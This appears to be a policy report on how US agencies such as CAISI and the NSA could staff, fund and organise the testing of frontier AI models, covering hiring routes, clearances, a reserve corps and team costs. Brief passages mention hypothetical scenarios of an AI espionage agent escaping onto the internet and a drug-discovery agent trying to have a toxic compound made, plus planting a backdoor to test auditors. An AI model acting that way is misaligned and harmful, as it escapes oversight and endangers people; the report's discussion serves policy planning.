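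The episode shows that being in the right department doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will listen to a testing team. It is weaker evidence that the testers should have worked for the NSA, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 even though the agency had its own reasons to want it. A testing team's influence depends on whether decision-makers want its advice, which neither a civilian nor an intelligence agency can count on.

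Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House had also left CAISI off the list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. An agency can probably manage for a few months with an acting director at its testing center, but a vacancy makes it hard to settle longer commitments, such as how many staff will work on classified tests next year.

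By October, the White House was moving closer to running the center itself. Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The three officials would be about one in seven of the staff LawAI counted in 2025, and senior staff are the hardest to replace.

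In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

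Both could be true, and they would affect a security agency in opposite ways. A center with direct access to the White House might have had more influence over the Mythos decision in June. But an agency deciding whether to connect a model to secret systems needs to know that the center would have reported the same findings if the White House had wanted a different answer. When the reporting line is informal, outsiders can't easily tell who saw a draft or asked for changes. An agency can partly protect itself by asking for the raw test records and having its own specialist repeat a few runs.

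### The dispute over where testing belongs

OpenAI has been one of CAISI's most prominent supporters. It called for a stronger CAISI in early June, around the time of the executive order, and the Associated Press reports that it has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI wants evaluation to stay in a civilian agency, and a company has practical reasons to prefer this. CAISI already knows the leading companies, and the Commerce Department has made it their main point of contact for testing. A company that sells models abroad would also find it easier to tell a French or Brazilian customer that a standards body, rather than a spy agency, had examined its product.

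OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. CAISI can't force it to do anything, and a company might reasonably prefer a tester with no legal powers to one with close ties to the military. The argument could still be right, because testers need companies to hand over unreleased models voluntarily, so a company's comfort with the tester affects what the tester gets to see.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a different case in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which his office published in full in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that published tests help the many American researchers and companies who build and evaluate models, and that CAISI's public work on Chinese models helps businesses avoid unsafe ones. One such study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found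 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

Budd asked the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together, with CAISI publishing as much as possible. He didn't ask it to choose CAISI over the NSA, whose "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources" he praised. His letter is a strong argument for keeping a public tester, but it gives less guidance on which body should decide whether a model is dangerous. Its example of Chinese models is also weaker now, because CAISI resumed or continued publishing on them within a month.

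The case for the NSA rests on its knowledge of secret networks and foreign attackers, its much larger workforce and its existing secure facilities. An NSA team would also follow the agency's own priorities. If the agency needed to know by Friday whether a new model could break into a particular military system, its director could order the test, while CAISI might already have three companies' models waiting to be tested. The executive order has also already given the NSA's director the job of deciding which models count as covered.

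The argument is strongest for hacking, the only danger the order's classified benchmark covers. It is much weaker for biology or chemistry, where the NSA has no obvious advantage and would need help from the national laboratories or the National Institutes of Health. CAISI already brings those bodies together through TRAINS. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If the NSA built a full team for every kind of danger, government agencies would also compete with each other for the same few researchers.

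A civilian institute can also promise more credibly than an intelligence agency to disclose new software flaws promptly, at least those found in its own unclassified tests. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so when a model finds a flaw, part of the agency may want to keep it secret and use it. The software's maker, or the company whose model found the flaw, might reasonably wonder whether the agency would disclose it.

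Moving the work to the NSA wouldn't remove it from politics either. The NSA's director answers to the defense secretary and the president, and in October Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. The strongest reason for the NSA to have its own testers is therefore that it needs quick answers to secret questions, and CAISI lacks the information and spare staff to provide them. For most other tests, the arguments favor a civilian institute that has enough money and a director with job security.

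### Bills and proposals for the center

No dedicated law sets CAISI's duties. Congress funds it, but the Commerce Department could reorganize it, as it did in 2025 by turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would change that. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

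The bill would write the center into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The full amount would be only $5 million more than CAISI had in 2026, including its loan, and about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling, then $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also wanted a higher figure. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do its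 current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. That limit could matter as much as the budget, because the center can do little with its money if it can't hire the people it needs.

Passing the bill could make it harder to abolish the center or quietly take away its duties, and a more stable future might help with recruitment. But writing CAISI into law would not by itself have kept Burns in his job, required the White House to consult Fall about Mythos, or stopped the order on publishing. To prevent such troubles, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term, require officials to consider the center's findings before restricting a model, or set a deadline for publishing unclassified results.

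Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the center, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats opposed as written. As of July, the sponsors had not formally introduced the bill.

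Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State Department. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with careful testing. The Energy Department looks like the best fit of the three for a security agency's purposes, since it has secure laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear and biological experts. But a move would disrupt a small team that has already had a turbulent year, and staff who chose a standards institute might not stay if the center moved to a department that works on weapons. The bill approved in June calls only for a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another part of Commerce or make it a separate agency within the department.

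FAS instead proposes working around the federal pay rules with a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money and run fellowships for NIST. It also proposes a larger CAISI and a new federally funded research center. Private money could bring in researchers quickly, but if it came from AI companies or their investors, CAISI would have to explain why its tests of those companies' models should be trusted.

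None of this had increased the center's regular funding by November, when the Associated Press still put it at $10 million a year. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then will have to be reintroduced.

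## Relying on think tanks, research centers and cleared advisers

When CAISI is too busy and the AI companies have a stake in the answer, an agency can bring in experts from research centers, universities, nonprofits and contractors. American law allows several ways to do this, which differ in who is eligible, how quickly they can start, and what work they may do.

### The routes into government

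The surge-capacity study by LawAI compares the main routes.

| Route | Who is eligible | Time to start | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research center | Staff of centers such as RAND and MITRE | Short, if the contract and clearances already exist | The agency | May advise the government but not decide for it |
| Contractor | Companies, nonprofits and universities | Weeks to two months under an existing contract, much longer for a new one | The agency | Same, and may not direct federal employees |
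| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) | Staff of universities, research centers and other nonprofits | Three to six months, sometimes a year | The agency, the lender or both | Two years, with one extension of up to two more; may not supervise federal employees |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise | No reliable average | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | May not do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
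| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category; most are open to company staff | Usually weeks or months | The agency | As little as 60 days a year in some categories |
| Special government employee (a status added to an appointment) | People already joining by another route | No separate hiring process | The agency, and the outside employer may keep paying too | 130 days in any 365 |

Research centers are usually the easiest place to start. RAND has studied how to protect model weights, and MITRE works on red-teaming. Federal contract rules give these centers unusual access to government information and, in return, bar them from using it to compete with private firms. However, none of them trains frontier models, so they may not know the newest methods.

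Contractors can be nearly as quick as in-house staff if the agency plans ahead. The Federal Emergency Management Agency signs contracts before disasters and places orders when one strikes, and a security agency could do the same with AI testing firms. Without such a contract, choosing a supplier can take up to two years. An agency can skip the usual open competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", but it still needs someone who knows which firm to hire.

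The White House budget office also tells agencies to keep "sufficient internal capability" to evaluate contractors' work and come up with alternatives when that work is critical or close to government decision-making. LawAI thinks crisis work on AI could fall into this category. If it does, an agency that hires a firm to test a model but has nobody who can question the results would fall short of that policy.

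Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) suit academics and nonprofit researchers. The lender can keep paying the employee's salary, so the loan may cost the agency nothing. But the act excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, and therefore most people with recent frontier experience. The lender can also end the loan at any time. A university might recall its best security researcher during a crisis because it needs that person itself.

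Agencies can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do regular employees' work. Oddly, this means an agency with no AI testers can bring in a consultant to test a model, while one with a small, overworked testing team may have to narrow the consultant's role, or its reviewers may refuse the appointment.

Schedule A lists exceptions to competitive hiring. One category lets agencies fill a "critical hiring need" for 30 days and extend the appointment once for another 30. Another lets professors work up to 130 days a year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can add a category for AI emergencies without waiting for Congress, which makes Schedule A the easiest of the routes to improve.

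Special government employees are exempt from some ethics rules and can keep an outside salary, but it is still a crime for them to work on a matter that directly affects their own finances. This is a serious obstacle for an engineer with stock in an AI company.

### Hiring and clearance times

LawAI concluded that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months, but the evidence for this figure is limited. Much of it comes from a guide by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government. The guide gives an average of three to six months for IPA loans and suggests that Schedule A takes about as long. LawAI's study has no comparable average for consultants. The three-to-six-month figure also describes ordinary hiring, and LawAI thinks an agency could conceivably make a Schedule A appointment for a critical need within days or a couple of weeks.

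Security clearances are probably the harder limit. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence can take six months to over a year. Past drug use may disqualify or deter some applicants. Only US citizens can get these clearances, and noncitizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to a White House report that LawAI cites.

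Suppose an agency starts hiring an expert in January and applies for the clearance the same day. If hiring takes four months and the clearance takes nine, the expert can begin unclassified work in May but can't see the secret evidence until October. Speeding up the hiring paperwork wouldn't change the October date.

The best remedy is for an agency to appoint experts in advance on an as-needed basis, complete their clearances, and leave them at their normal jobs until it calls them. Agencies could also use more interim clearances and accept each other's background checks more readily, as LawAI recommends. But these measures require somebody to decide before a crisis which skills will matter and who has them.

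### The case against permanent teams

LawAI gives four reasons for not relying on permanent staff alone. Competitive salaries for hundreds of specialists would cost too much and exceed federal pay caps. The specialists' knowledge would go out of date, since the newest expertise is usually at the AI companies. An agency can't know which specialists the next crisis will require. Permanent hiring is also slow and rigid, while a surge arrangement prepared in advance can bring people in quickly.

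The cost argument depends heavily on how many specialists an agency hires. If each cost $1 million a year, ten would cost $10 million and 300 would cost $300 million. Permanent staff also do useful work between crises, such as testing new models and advising buyers.

Agency employees' knowledge goes out of date, but so does a reservist's if they leave frontier work, and a reservist who stays may have promised their employer not to reveal its methods. Much of what an agency needs to know in an emergency changes slowly, such as how to design a fair test or tell whether a file is a working copy of a model. Agencies can keep their own people fairly current by giving them new models to test. The IPA also lets an agency lend an employee to a university or nonprofit for a year or two.

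The best reason to rely on outsiders is that agencies can't be sure what the next crisis will be. The study describes seven scenarios, including a public model that works out classified details of spy satellite coverage, an AI espionage agent that escapes onto the internet, and a drug-discovery agent that tries to have a toxic compound made. No team of ten could have deep expertise in all of them. Borrowing makes sense for a specialist whom the agency might need for two weeks in five years.

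As for speed, a reserve prepared in advance is quicker than permanent hiring, but people whom the agency already employs are quicker still.

All of this is compatible with having a small team. LawAI itself calls permanent capacity important, and notes that newcomers on short appointments find it hard to manage or lead projects. Existing staff may have to learn enough about AI to fill those roles.

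### The first week after a theft

One of the study's scenarios shows what that small team would do. Hackers break into an AI company, steal the weights of a model with strong abilities in biological design, and post them on criminal forums. The company had been withholding the model while it built safeguards. The following timeline is hypothetical and assumes the model is about the size of GLM-5.2, whose weights take up roughly 750 gigabytes.

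On Monday, the company notices that a large amount of data left its network overnight and calls the FBI, which leads investigations of computer intrusions. At one gigabit per second, the thieves would have needed only 100 minutes to copy the weights, so the agencies should assume they have everything. The only people available are government employees and the company's own staff. Somebody has to ask which files were taken, which version of the model they contain, and whether they were encrypted and the key was stolen too. If an official asks only whether "the model" is gone, an honest answer may not resolve any of these questions.

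Testers don't have to wait for a stolen copy, because the company still has the original. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, they can start work on Tuesday, and biologists from the national laboratories can join. They should ask for a version without safeguards, because the thieves could remove the safeguards. They also need the company's earlier test records, including the token caps and the number of attempts, to see which dangers nobody has tested properly.

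On Wednesday, a file appears on a forum, and investigators compare its digital fingerprint with that of the company's original. A match proves that the file is genuine, but the thieves may have compressed or altered it, so if the fingerprints differ, an engineer has to run the file in an isolated facility and compare its behavior with the original's. Research center staff with clearances can be there by Wednesday if the agency already has a suitable contract with their center.

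On Thursday, officials want to know who could use the stolen model. Like GLM-5.2, it needs at least six Nvidia H200 chips, or three if the thieves compress the weights to half their size, probably with some loss of quality. Most home computers can't provide that much capacity, but it is easy to rent, so the agencies might ask cloud companies to look for customers running the model. Consultants whom the agency appointed and cleared in advance could arrive the same day. Other outside experts can help by phone with whatever isn't secret.

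On Friday, the testers have early results on how well the model plans dangerous experiments, but nobody has had time to check the plans in a laboratory. Officials still have to decide whether to ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more strictly, and how much to tell other AI developers about the break-in.

By the weekend, any expert the agency started recruiting on Monday is probably still filling out forms. A Schedule A appointment might let the first of them start unclassified work a week or two later. Someone who needs a new Top Secret clearance may not see the secret evidence for six months or more.

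In the first week, the agency therefore relies mostly on people the government already employs, has under contract or has cleared. The robbed company's engineers know the model best, but they have reasons to play down the damage. An agency needs at least one employee who can tell when an answer is incomplete and who knows which biologist, weights specialist and testing group to call right away. Without that person, the agency could spend half the week working out what kind of expert it needs.

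Other agencies may not have people to spare. Horizon wrote in June 2026 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would help warn the operators of critical systems, had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year. In a crisis, agencies might also compete for the same few outsiders because they have no shared list of who is available.

### The reserve corps

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. When the government called them up, they would serve briefly as special government employees, with pay and job protection like that of military reservists. The corps is the only one of the study's six recommendations that LawAI thinks might be enough by itself.

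The list of reservists would have to be much longer than the number the government expects to need. Suppose a crisis requires ten people with a particular skill, and each reservist has a 60% chance of being free. The government would need 23 on the list to be 95% sure of getting ten. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that reservists' availability is independent. If hackers steal from one AI company, its rivals will want to keep their own security researchers at work, so the same emergency could make half the list unavailable. A reserve drawn partly from universities and research centers would be less exposed to this problem.

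The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gives OPM 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline without enrolling anyone. The memorandum sets no size, budget, pay or clearance rules, and does not specify which agency would call reservists up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds only that the members would be "top non-governmental experts".

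Within a week, the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) noted that the memorandum doesn't explain how the government would create the reserve or on what terms it could draw on companies' staff and proprietary knowledge. It also asked whether companies that do business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might be informally expected to take part. Such an expectation might fill the reserve quickly, but companies lending staff to protect their contracts would have little reason to send their best people.

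Since June, public steps have mostly concerned ordinary recruiting. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). Junior engineers can build test tools and run evaluations, but a reserve is supposed to supply experienced specialists.

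OPM also has fewer people to build the reserve. It had shrunk its workforce by a third and was seeking more cuts in July, according to Heckman (2026), *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*. The cuts may not have reached the staff who would do this work. But vetting AI experts takes recruiters who can tell a good expert from a merely well-known one, and LawAI had already found such recruiters scarce across the government.

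### Tech Force, fellowships and the Army's executives

OPM's Tech Force, launched in 2025, places technologists in federal agencies for limited terms. The June executive order directs OPM to use the program to hire more cybersecurity staff. Tech Force could strengthen a permanent team, and its former members would be natural recruits for a reserve, but it is not designed to supply people within days.

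FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* also questions whether Tech Force hires as efficiently as it could. In truly pooled hiring, agencies recruit, assess and interview candidates together and make offers at the same time, so a candidate applies once and many agencies consider them. FAS thinks this works well for surge hiring, but that Tech Force doesn't really do it, despite better marketing and new partnerships with companies.

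Horizon launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to put experienced technical and policy people into federal offices as soon as possible. A fellow who arrives before a crisis can learn how the office works and whom to call, which a consultant brought in during the crisis can't. But fellows leave, and an office that relies on them has to teach each new one its procedures. Horizon described the shortage of such staff as urgent while recruiting for its own program, although LawAI's interviewees had reported much the same shortage a year earlier.

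In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology, and its members serve part-time alongside their civilian work.

The commissions show that the government can find a formal role for people who would never take a full-time federal job. But senior executives are better suited to advising generals on strategy than to working out why a model failed a test. The Army would have to commission their engineers for that work. Some of the executives' companies also sell to the military, which raises the question of whether those companies could gain undue influence over it.

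### Testing groups and licensed auditors

Nonprofits such as METR and firms such as Irregular test models from outside government, and they can do a great deal without clearances. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and study it for months, or test a released model through its public interface. Outside groups can also invent better tests and publish their methods, which an agency can then use on secret targets.

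Outside groups can't test a model against a classified network and have no right to see it before release. Defense One describes even the government's pre-release testing program as voluntary. Outside groups are in a weaker position because a company that dislikes their findings can choose not to invite them back. A company can also insist on cuts before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's October report. An agency that relied on the published version would have had METR's conclusions without the best reasons for believing them.

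An agency could get more from these groups by paying for some of their staff to hold clearances and by asking companies to let the groups share their full findings with the agency. It would still need someone who could read the findings critically.

Licensing would address the problem of access. Under the draft Great American AI Act, no frontier company could avoid an audit, even if it ignored the auditor's advice. Over time, the country would have people outside the companies who knew the leading models well, and some of them could join a reserve.

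For such audits to be useful to a security agency, the law would have to give the agency a right to see the full reports, and some of the auditors would need clearances. Annual audits would miss most new models, so the law would also have to require an audit before each major release. If companies could choose their own auditors, they might prefer lenient ones, which is another form of capture.

The licensing body would need experts too. It could test an auditor's competence by planting a known backdoor in a test model and seeing whether the auditor finds it, or by repeating part of an audit and comparing the results. The draft would give this job to CAISI's successor. If five of the center's roughly 20 people checked auditors full time, they would no longer be testing models.

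## What an in-house team costs

A team of 30 frontier AI researchers would be larger than CAISI was in late 2025 but tiny by the standards of an intelligence agency. The agency would have to pay their salaries, buy the computing they use, give them secure rooms and machines for classified work, and replace anyone who leaves. Computing would probably cost more than salaries if the team worked the way researchers at AI companies now do, although low federal pay is the best-known obstacle.

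### Pay ceilings and the gap with companies

The General Schedule sets the pay of most white-collar federal employees. Some agencies can go above its ceiling for certain posts.

| Pay route | Highest salary in 2026 | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Most white-collar federal staff |
| Senior scientific and technical posts | Up to $228,000 | A limited number of specialists, including at NIST |
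| NSA special rate for cyber work | $228,000 | Staff in posts that the NSA's director certifies |
| NSA special rate for named experts | About $292,000, the vice president's official salary | At most 100 people at a time |

The NSA can pay a few people considerably more than CAISI normally can, but its special rates are for people who carry out its cyber mission. A researcher who tests models for hacking ability would plausibly qualify, while one who tests whether they can help with biological weapons might not. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, can hire scientists for limited terms under a separate power and pay some of them more than the General Schedule allows.

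Even the highest of these salaries is far below what companies pay. FAS's multiples for AI companies, applied to the 2026 ceiling, give about $394,000 a year for a new PhD (twice the ceiling) and at least $986,000 for a senior researcher (five times). A senior researcher who spent five years in an ordinary federal post would give up nearly $4 million before tax. At the NSA's top rate, the company salary would still be about 3.4 times as high. However, company pay usually includes a lot of stock, which can lose value.

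Agencies can add a retention bonus of up to 25% of salary, but for most staff total annual pay can't exceed $253,100. The agencies also offer a pension, a fairly secure job and unusual work. A tester at the NSA might get to compare unreleased models from competing companies, which nobody inside those companies can do.

FAS reports that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts, even at drastically lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. It cites this in arguing for a new federally funded research center, which could pay more than the civil service and let its staff publish. The argument applies much less to the NSA, because most of what its testers learned would be secret.

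### What the researchers would use in computing

OpenAI has published the best figures on how much AI a frontier researcher uses. It reported in September 2026 that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is two doublings in about two months, which fits Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. An agency that fixed its budget in October would need eight times as much money if use then doubled three more times.

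The list price is what an outside customer pays before any discount. OpenAI runs its own models, so it probably spends less than $2,400, but an agency would pay as a customer.

Multiplying the median by 30 could also give too low a total, because a few people use far more than everyone else. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's research staff each used more than $7,000 a day. If 27 members of a team each used $600 a day and three each used $7,000, the team would spend $37,200 a day, about twice the total based on the median. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the median for a small testing team could be higher or lower.

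These figures cover the agents that help researchers, but a testing team also has to run the models it tests. The British institute's ten attempts at a mock network attack used up to 100 million tokens each. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost at most $10,000 in total. A more thorough program, with 100 tasks, 100 attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost $5 million per model. Testing ten models a year that way would cost $50 million, several times the team's pay.

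Older plans for government testing assumed much less computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It put computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $5.7 million. At the institute's staffing rates, that is about $31,000 a year per employee, which OpenAI's median researcher would use in 13 working days. FAS also assumed millions of dollars a year when it estimated the cost of its proposed research center. Both could still be right about the minimum an evaluator needs, because OpenAI's staff develop new models as well as measure them.

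### A budget for 30 people

The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It multiplies the 2025 salary ceiling of $195,200 by 1.8, a ratio it based on NIST's accounts, to cover benefits, buildings and administration. At that rate, a team of thirty would cost $10.5 million a year.

If each of them used $2,400 of AI on 230 working days, computing would add $16.6 million:

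30 × 230 × $2,400 = $16,560,000

The total would be $27.1 million a year, with computing making up about 61% of it.

To estimate the cost at company rates, suppose 20 of the researchers are recent PhDs earning twice the federal ceiling and 10 are senior people earning five times the ceiling. Average pay rises to about $586,000. If overhead per person stays the same in dollars, the team costs $22.2 million, excluding the cost of computing.

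| | A tenth of the computing ($1.7 million) | OpenAI's October median ($16.6 million) | Ten times the computing ($165.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pay | $12.2 million | $27.1 million | $176.1 million |
| Company pay | $23.9 million | $38.8 million | $187.8 million |

Paying company salaries instead of federal ones nearly doubles the cost of a team that uses little computing, but adds less than 7% for a team that uses ten times OpenAI's median. An agency that can afford the computing in the right-hand column can also afford the salaries, so the obstacle there is the legal ceiling on pay. Paying ten of the 30 staff at the NSA's top special rate would add just under $1 million a year to the federal figures, which looks like good value if it keeps the people who would be hardest to replace.

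Low federal pay also affects whether an agency should spend on people or agents. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that result is taken at face value, 18 people with agents would be worth 30 without them. At company pay, the team of 18 would cost roughly $23 million a year, including agents, and the team of 30 roughly $22 million. At federal pay, the team of 18 would cost $16.2 million and the team of 30 only $10.5 million.

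The agency might still prefer the smaller team because it can't find 30 good people at federal pay. A survey answer about a hypothetical trade is also weak evidence, particularly for testing, where somebody has to check what the agents report.

### Secure facilities and the NSA's reported billions

The $27.1 million figure is based on researchers paying the ordinary price to use AI on a company's servers. They can't do that for classified work, which needs a copy of the model on secure machines.

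In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), which cites current and former officials. The Next Web reports that the money will pay for specialized federal data centers, and that a chip shortage had kept the agencies from fully installing or testing the latest models. Researchers hired during that shortage would have had trouble doing their work.

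The team's ordinary budget would be about 0.3% of the $9 billion for chips. Those chips are for running AI across the spy agencies, and a testing team would use only some of them, so the percentage understates the cost of the researchers relative to the chips they would use.

Secure machines also cost money when nobody is using them. An eight-chip server at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $175,000 a year if it runs all the time. If the team uses it a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs four times as much. Companies avoid this by sharing machines among many customers. An agency can share only with others that have the right clearances. Several agencies could share one secure computing center even if each kept its own researchers.

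The largest reported figure for testing is the billions of dollars that the NSA was spending in 2026, with computing the largest part, according to *Classified Estimates Show the NSA Is Paying Billions to Test AI Models* (The Washington Sun, September 2026). Outsiders can't check the classified estimates, and the agency may end up spending a different amount.

A total in the billions also doesn't show what the NSA counts as testing. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $1 billion would buy a million attempts of 100 million tokens each. If the NSA tested 20 models a year, it could make 50,000 attempts with each, compared with the British institute's ten on each mock network. Evaluation alone therefore probably doesn't explain spending on that scale.

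It seems more likely that the total includes chips and buildings that the agency will use for years, or the use of AI to attack the military's own networks in search of weaknesses, which tests the networks more than the model. The figure could also overlap with the $9 billion, so adding the two together would be a mistake. Either way, the figure is poor evidence of what a team of evaluators costs, and it doesn't show how many researchers the NSA has or how good they are.

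### Who would take the job

More people with frontier experience may be available than a year ago. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a public appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

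A few prominent resignations don't show how many people are leaving, and those who leave over safety won't necessarily want to work for a spy agency. Some may object to surveillance or weapons. Others will prefer a nonprofit or a university, where they can speak publicly about what worries them.

Citizenship rules shrink the pool further. If noncitizens make up the same share of researchers leaving companies as they did of 2022's AI PhDs (59%), only 41 of every 100 could get a full clearance. If half of those would consider a security agency, and a third of that half would accept the pay, about seven would remain, and the agency would need some 440 departures to fill 30 posts. The half and the third are guesses, but even generous guesses leave a small share of the original 100.

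Many people want to do public work on AI. A single policy fellowship drew 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But many people who would make good policy fellows could not run a difficult evaluation, and the number of applicants doesn't show how many are citizens or would want a permanent government job.

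The most realistic senior recruits may be researchers who already have several million dollars in company stock and can afford to take a federal salary. They would generally have to sell the stock or stay out of decisions that affect its value. Shares are easier to sell once a company is publicly listed, though employees usually have to wait some months after the listing. If they sell to meet ethics rules, federal law lets them postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting in approved funds or government bonds.

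The NSA could also train its own mathematicians and security specialists, who are citizens with clearances and have already accepted government pay. A good mathematician could probably learn to run and question evaluations within a year, especially with AI agents doing much of the programming. The retrained staff would still need a few colleagues who know from experience how frontier models behave during training and testing.

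### How long they would stay

There is little public evidence on how long AI experts stay in government. The NSA doesn't publish this figure for its AI researchers. The known departures from CAISI and Homeland Security's AI Corps don't show how long staff stay on average, and politics probably affected the departures from CAISI.

Even without good data, a simple calculation can show how much turnover would matter. Suppose the agency needs nine months to fill an empty post with someone who has a clearance. If researchers stay for two years on average, each post is occupied 24 months out of every 33, so a team with 30 posts has about 22 people at work. If they stay for five years, it has about 26. To keep 30 people at work with two-year stays, the agency would need about 41 posts or need to start hiring replacements before anyone resigned.

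New hires also cost money before they can do classified work. If a recruit starts after four months and gets a clearance after nine, the agency pays for five months of unclassified work, at about $146,000 per person. With 15 recruits a year, that comes to about $2.2 million annually. The money isn't wasted if the agency has useful unclassified work ready, such as testing Chinese open-weight models.

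The Institute for Progress suggests hiring many engineers at the start and moving them to other work later, because an evaluation, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". Hacking tests seem to go out of date sooner, since the British institute's short tasks have already become too easy. A team that lost half of its test designers after two years would probably be left with tests that no longer separated the best models from the rest.

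### Who should pay

Taxpayers now pay for most government testing, and the sums are small by defense standards. The Institute for Progress compares its $84 million figure for CAISI with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Publicly funded testers can report bad results without losing a company's support. But they depend on Congress and the White House, which can cut their budget or discourage unwelcome findings.

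The companies could pay instead, since they profit from the models and create the need for the tests. Drug companies already pay fees that cover much of the cost of American drug reviews, and national banks pay for the office that supervises them. Federal agencies generally have to hand outside money to the Treasury unless Congress has let them keep it, so the NSA couldn't fund the tests just by billing Anthropic.

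Charging companies for tests would give the team a financial reason to avoid results they dislike. Suppose the 30-person team charged $1 million for each model and needed 27 tests a year to cover its costs. A company that submitted six models would provide 22% of the budget. If that company disliked a result and left the voluntary program, the team would lose enough money to employ 17 people.

A compulsory levy would avoid most of that pressure. Congress could base it on revenue or on the computing a company uses for training, collect it whether or not the company submitted a model, and set the rate several years ahead. A company could still lobby Congress to lower it, but couldn't punish the testers for one bad report.

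Donations are a weaker arrangement because a donor can stop giving at any time. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a NIST Foundation of the kind FAS describes. The Institute for Progress sensibly wants the foundation to fund fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations still pay for the core work. The institute also mentions that other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, though only as a stopgap. This would let the NSA pay for unclassified tests without hiring more people.

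Companies can also let testers use a model free of charge. This saves money but gives the company some control over the test. If the company donated too few tokens, the model would look weaker than it is, even though taxpayers were paying all the testers' salaries. Testers need enough money to buy any other tokens they need, and an agreement that lets them do so.

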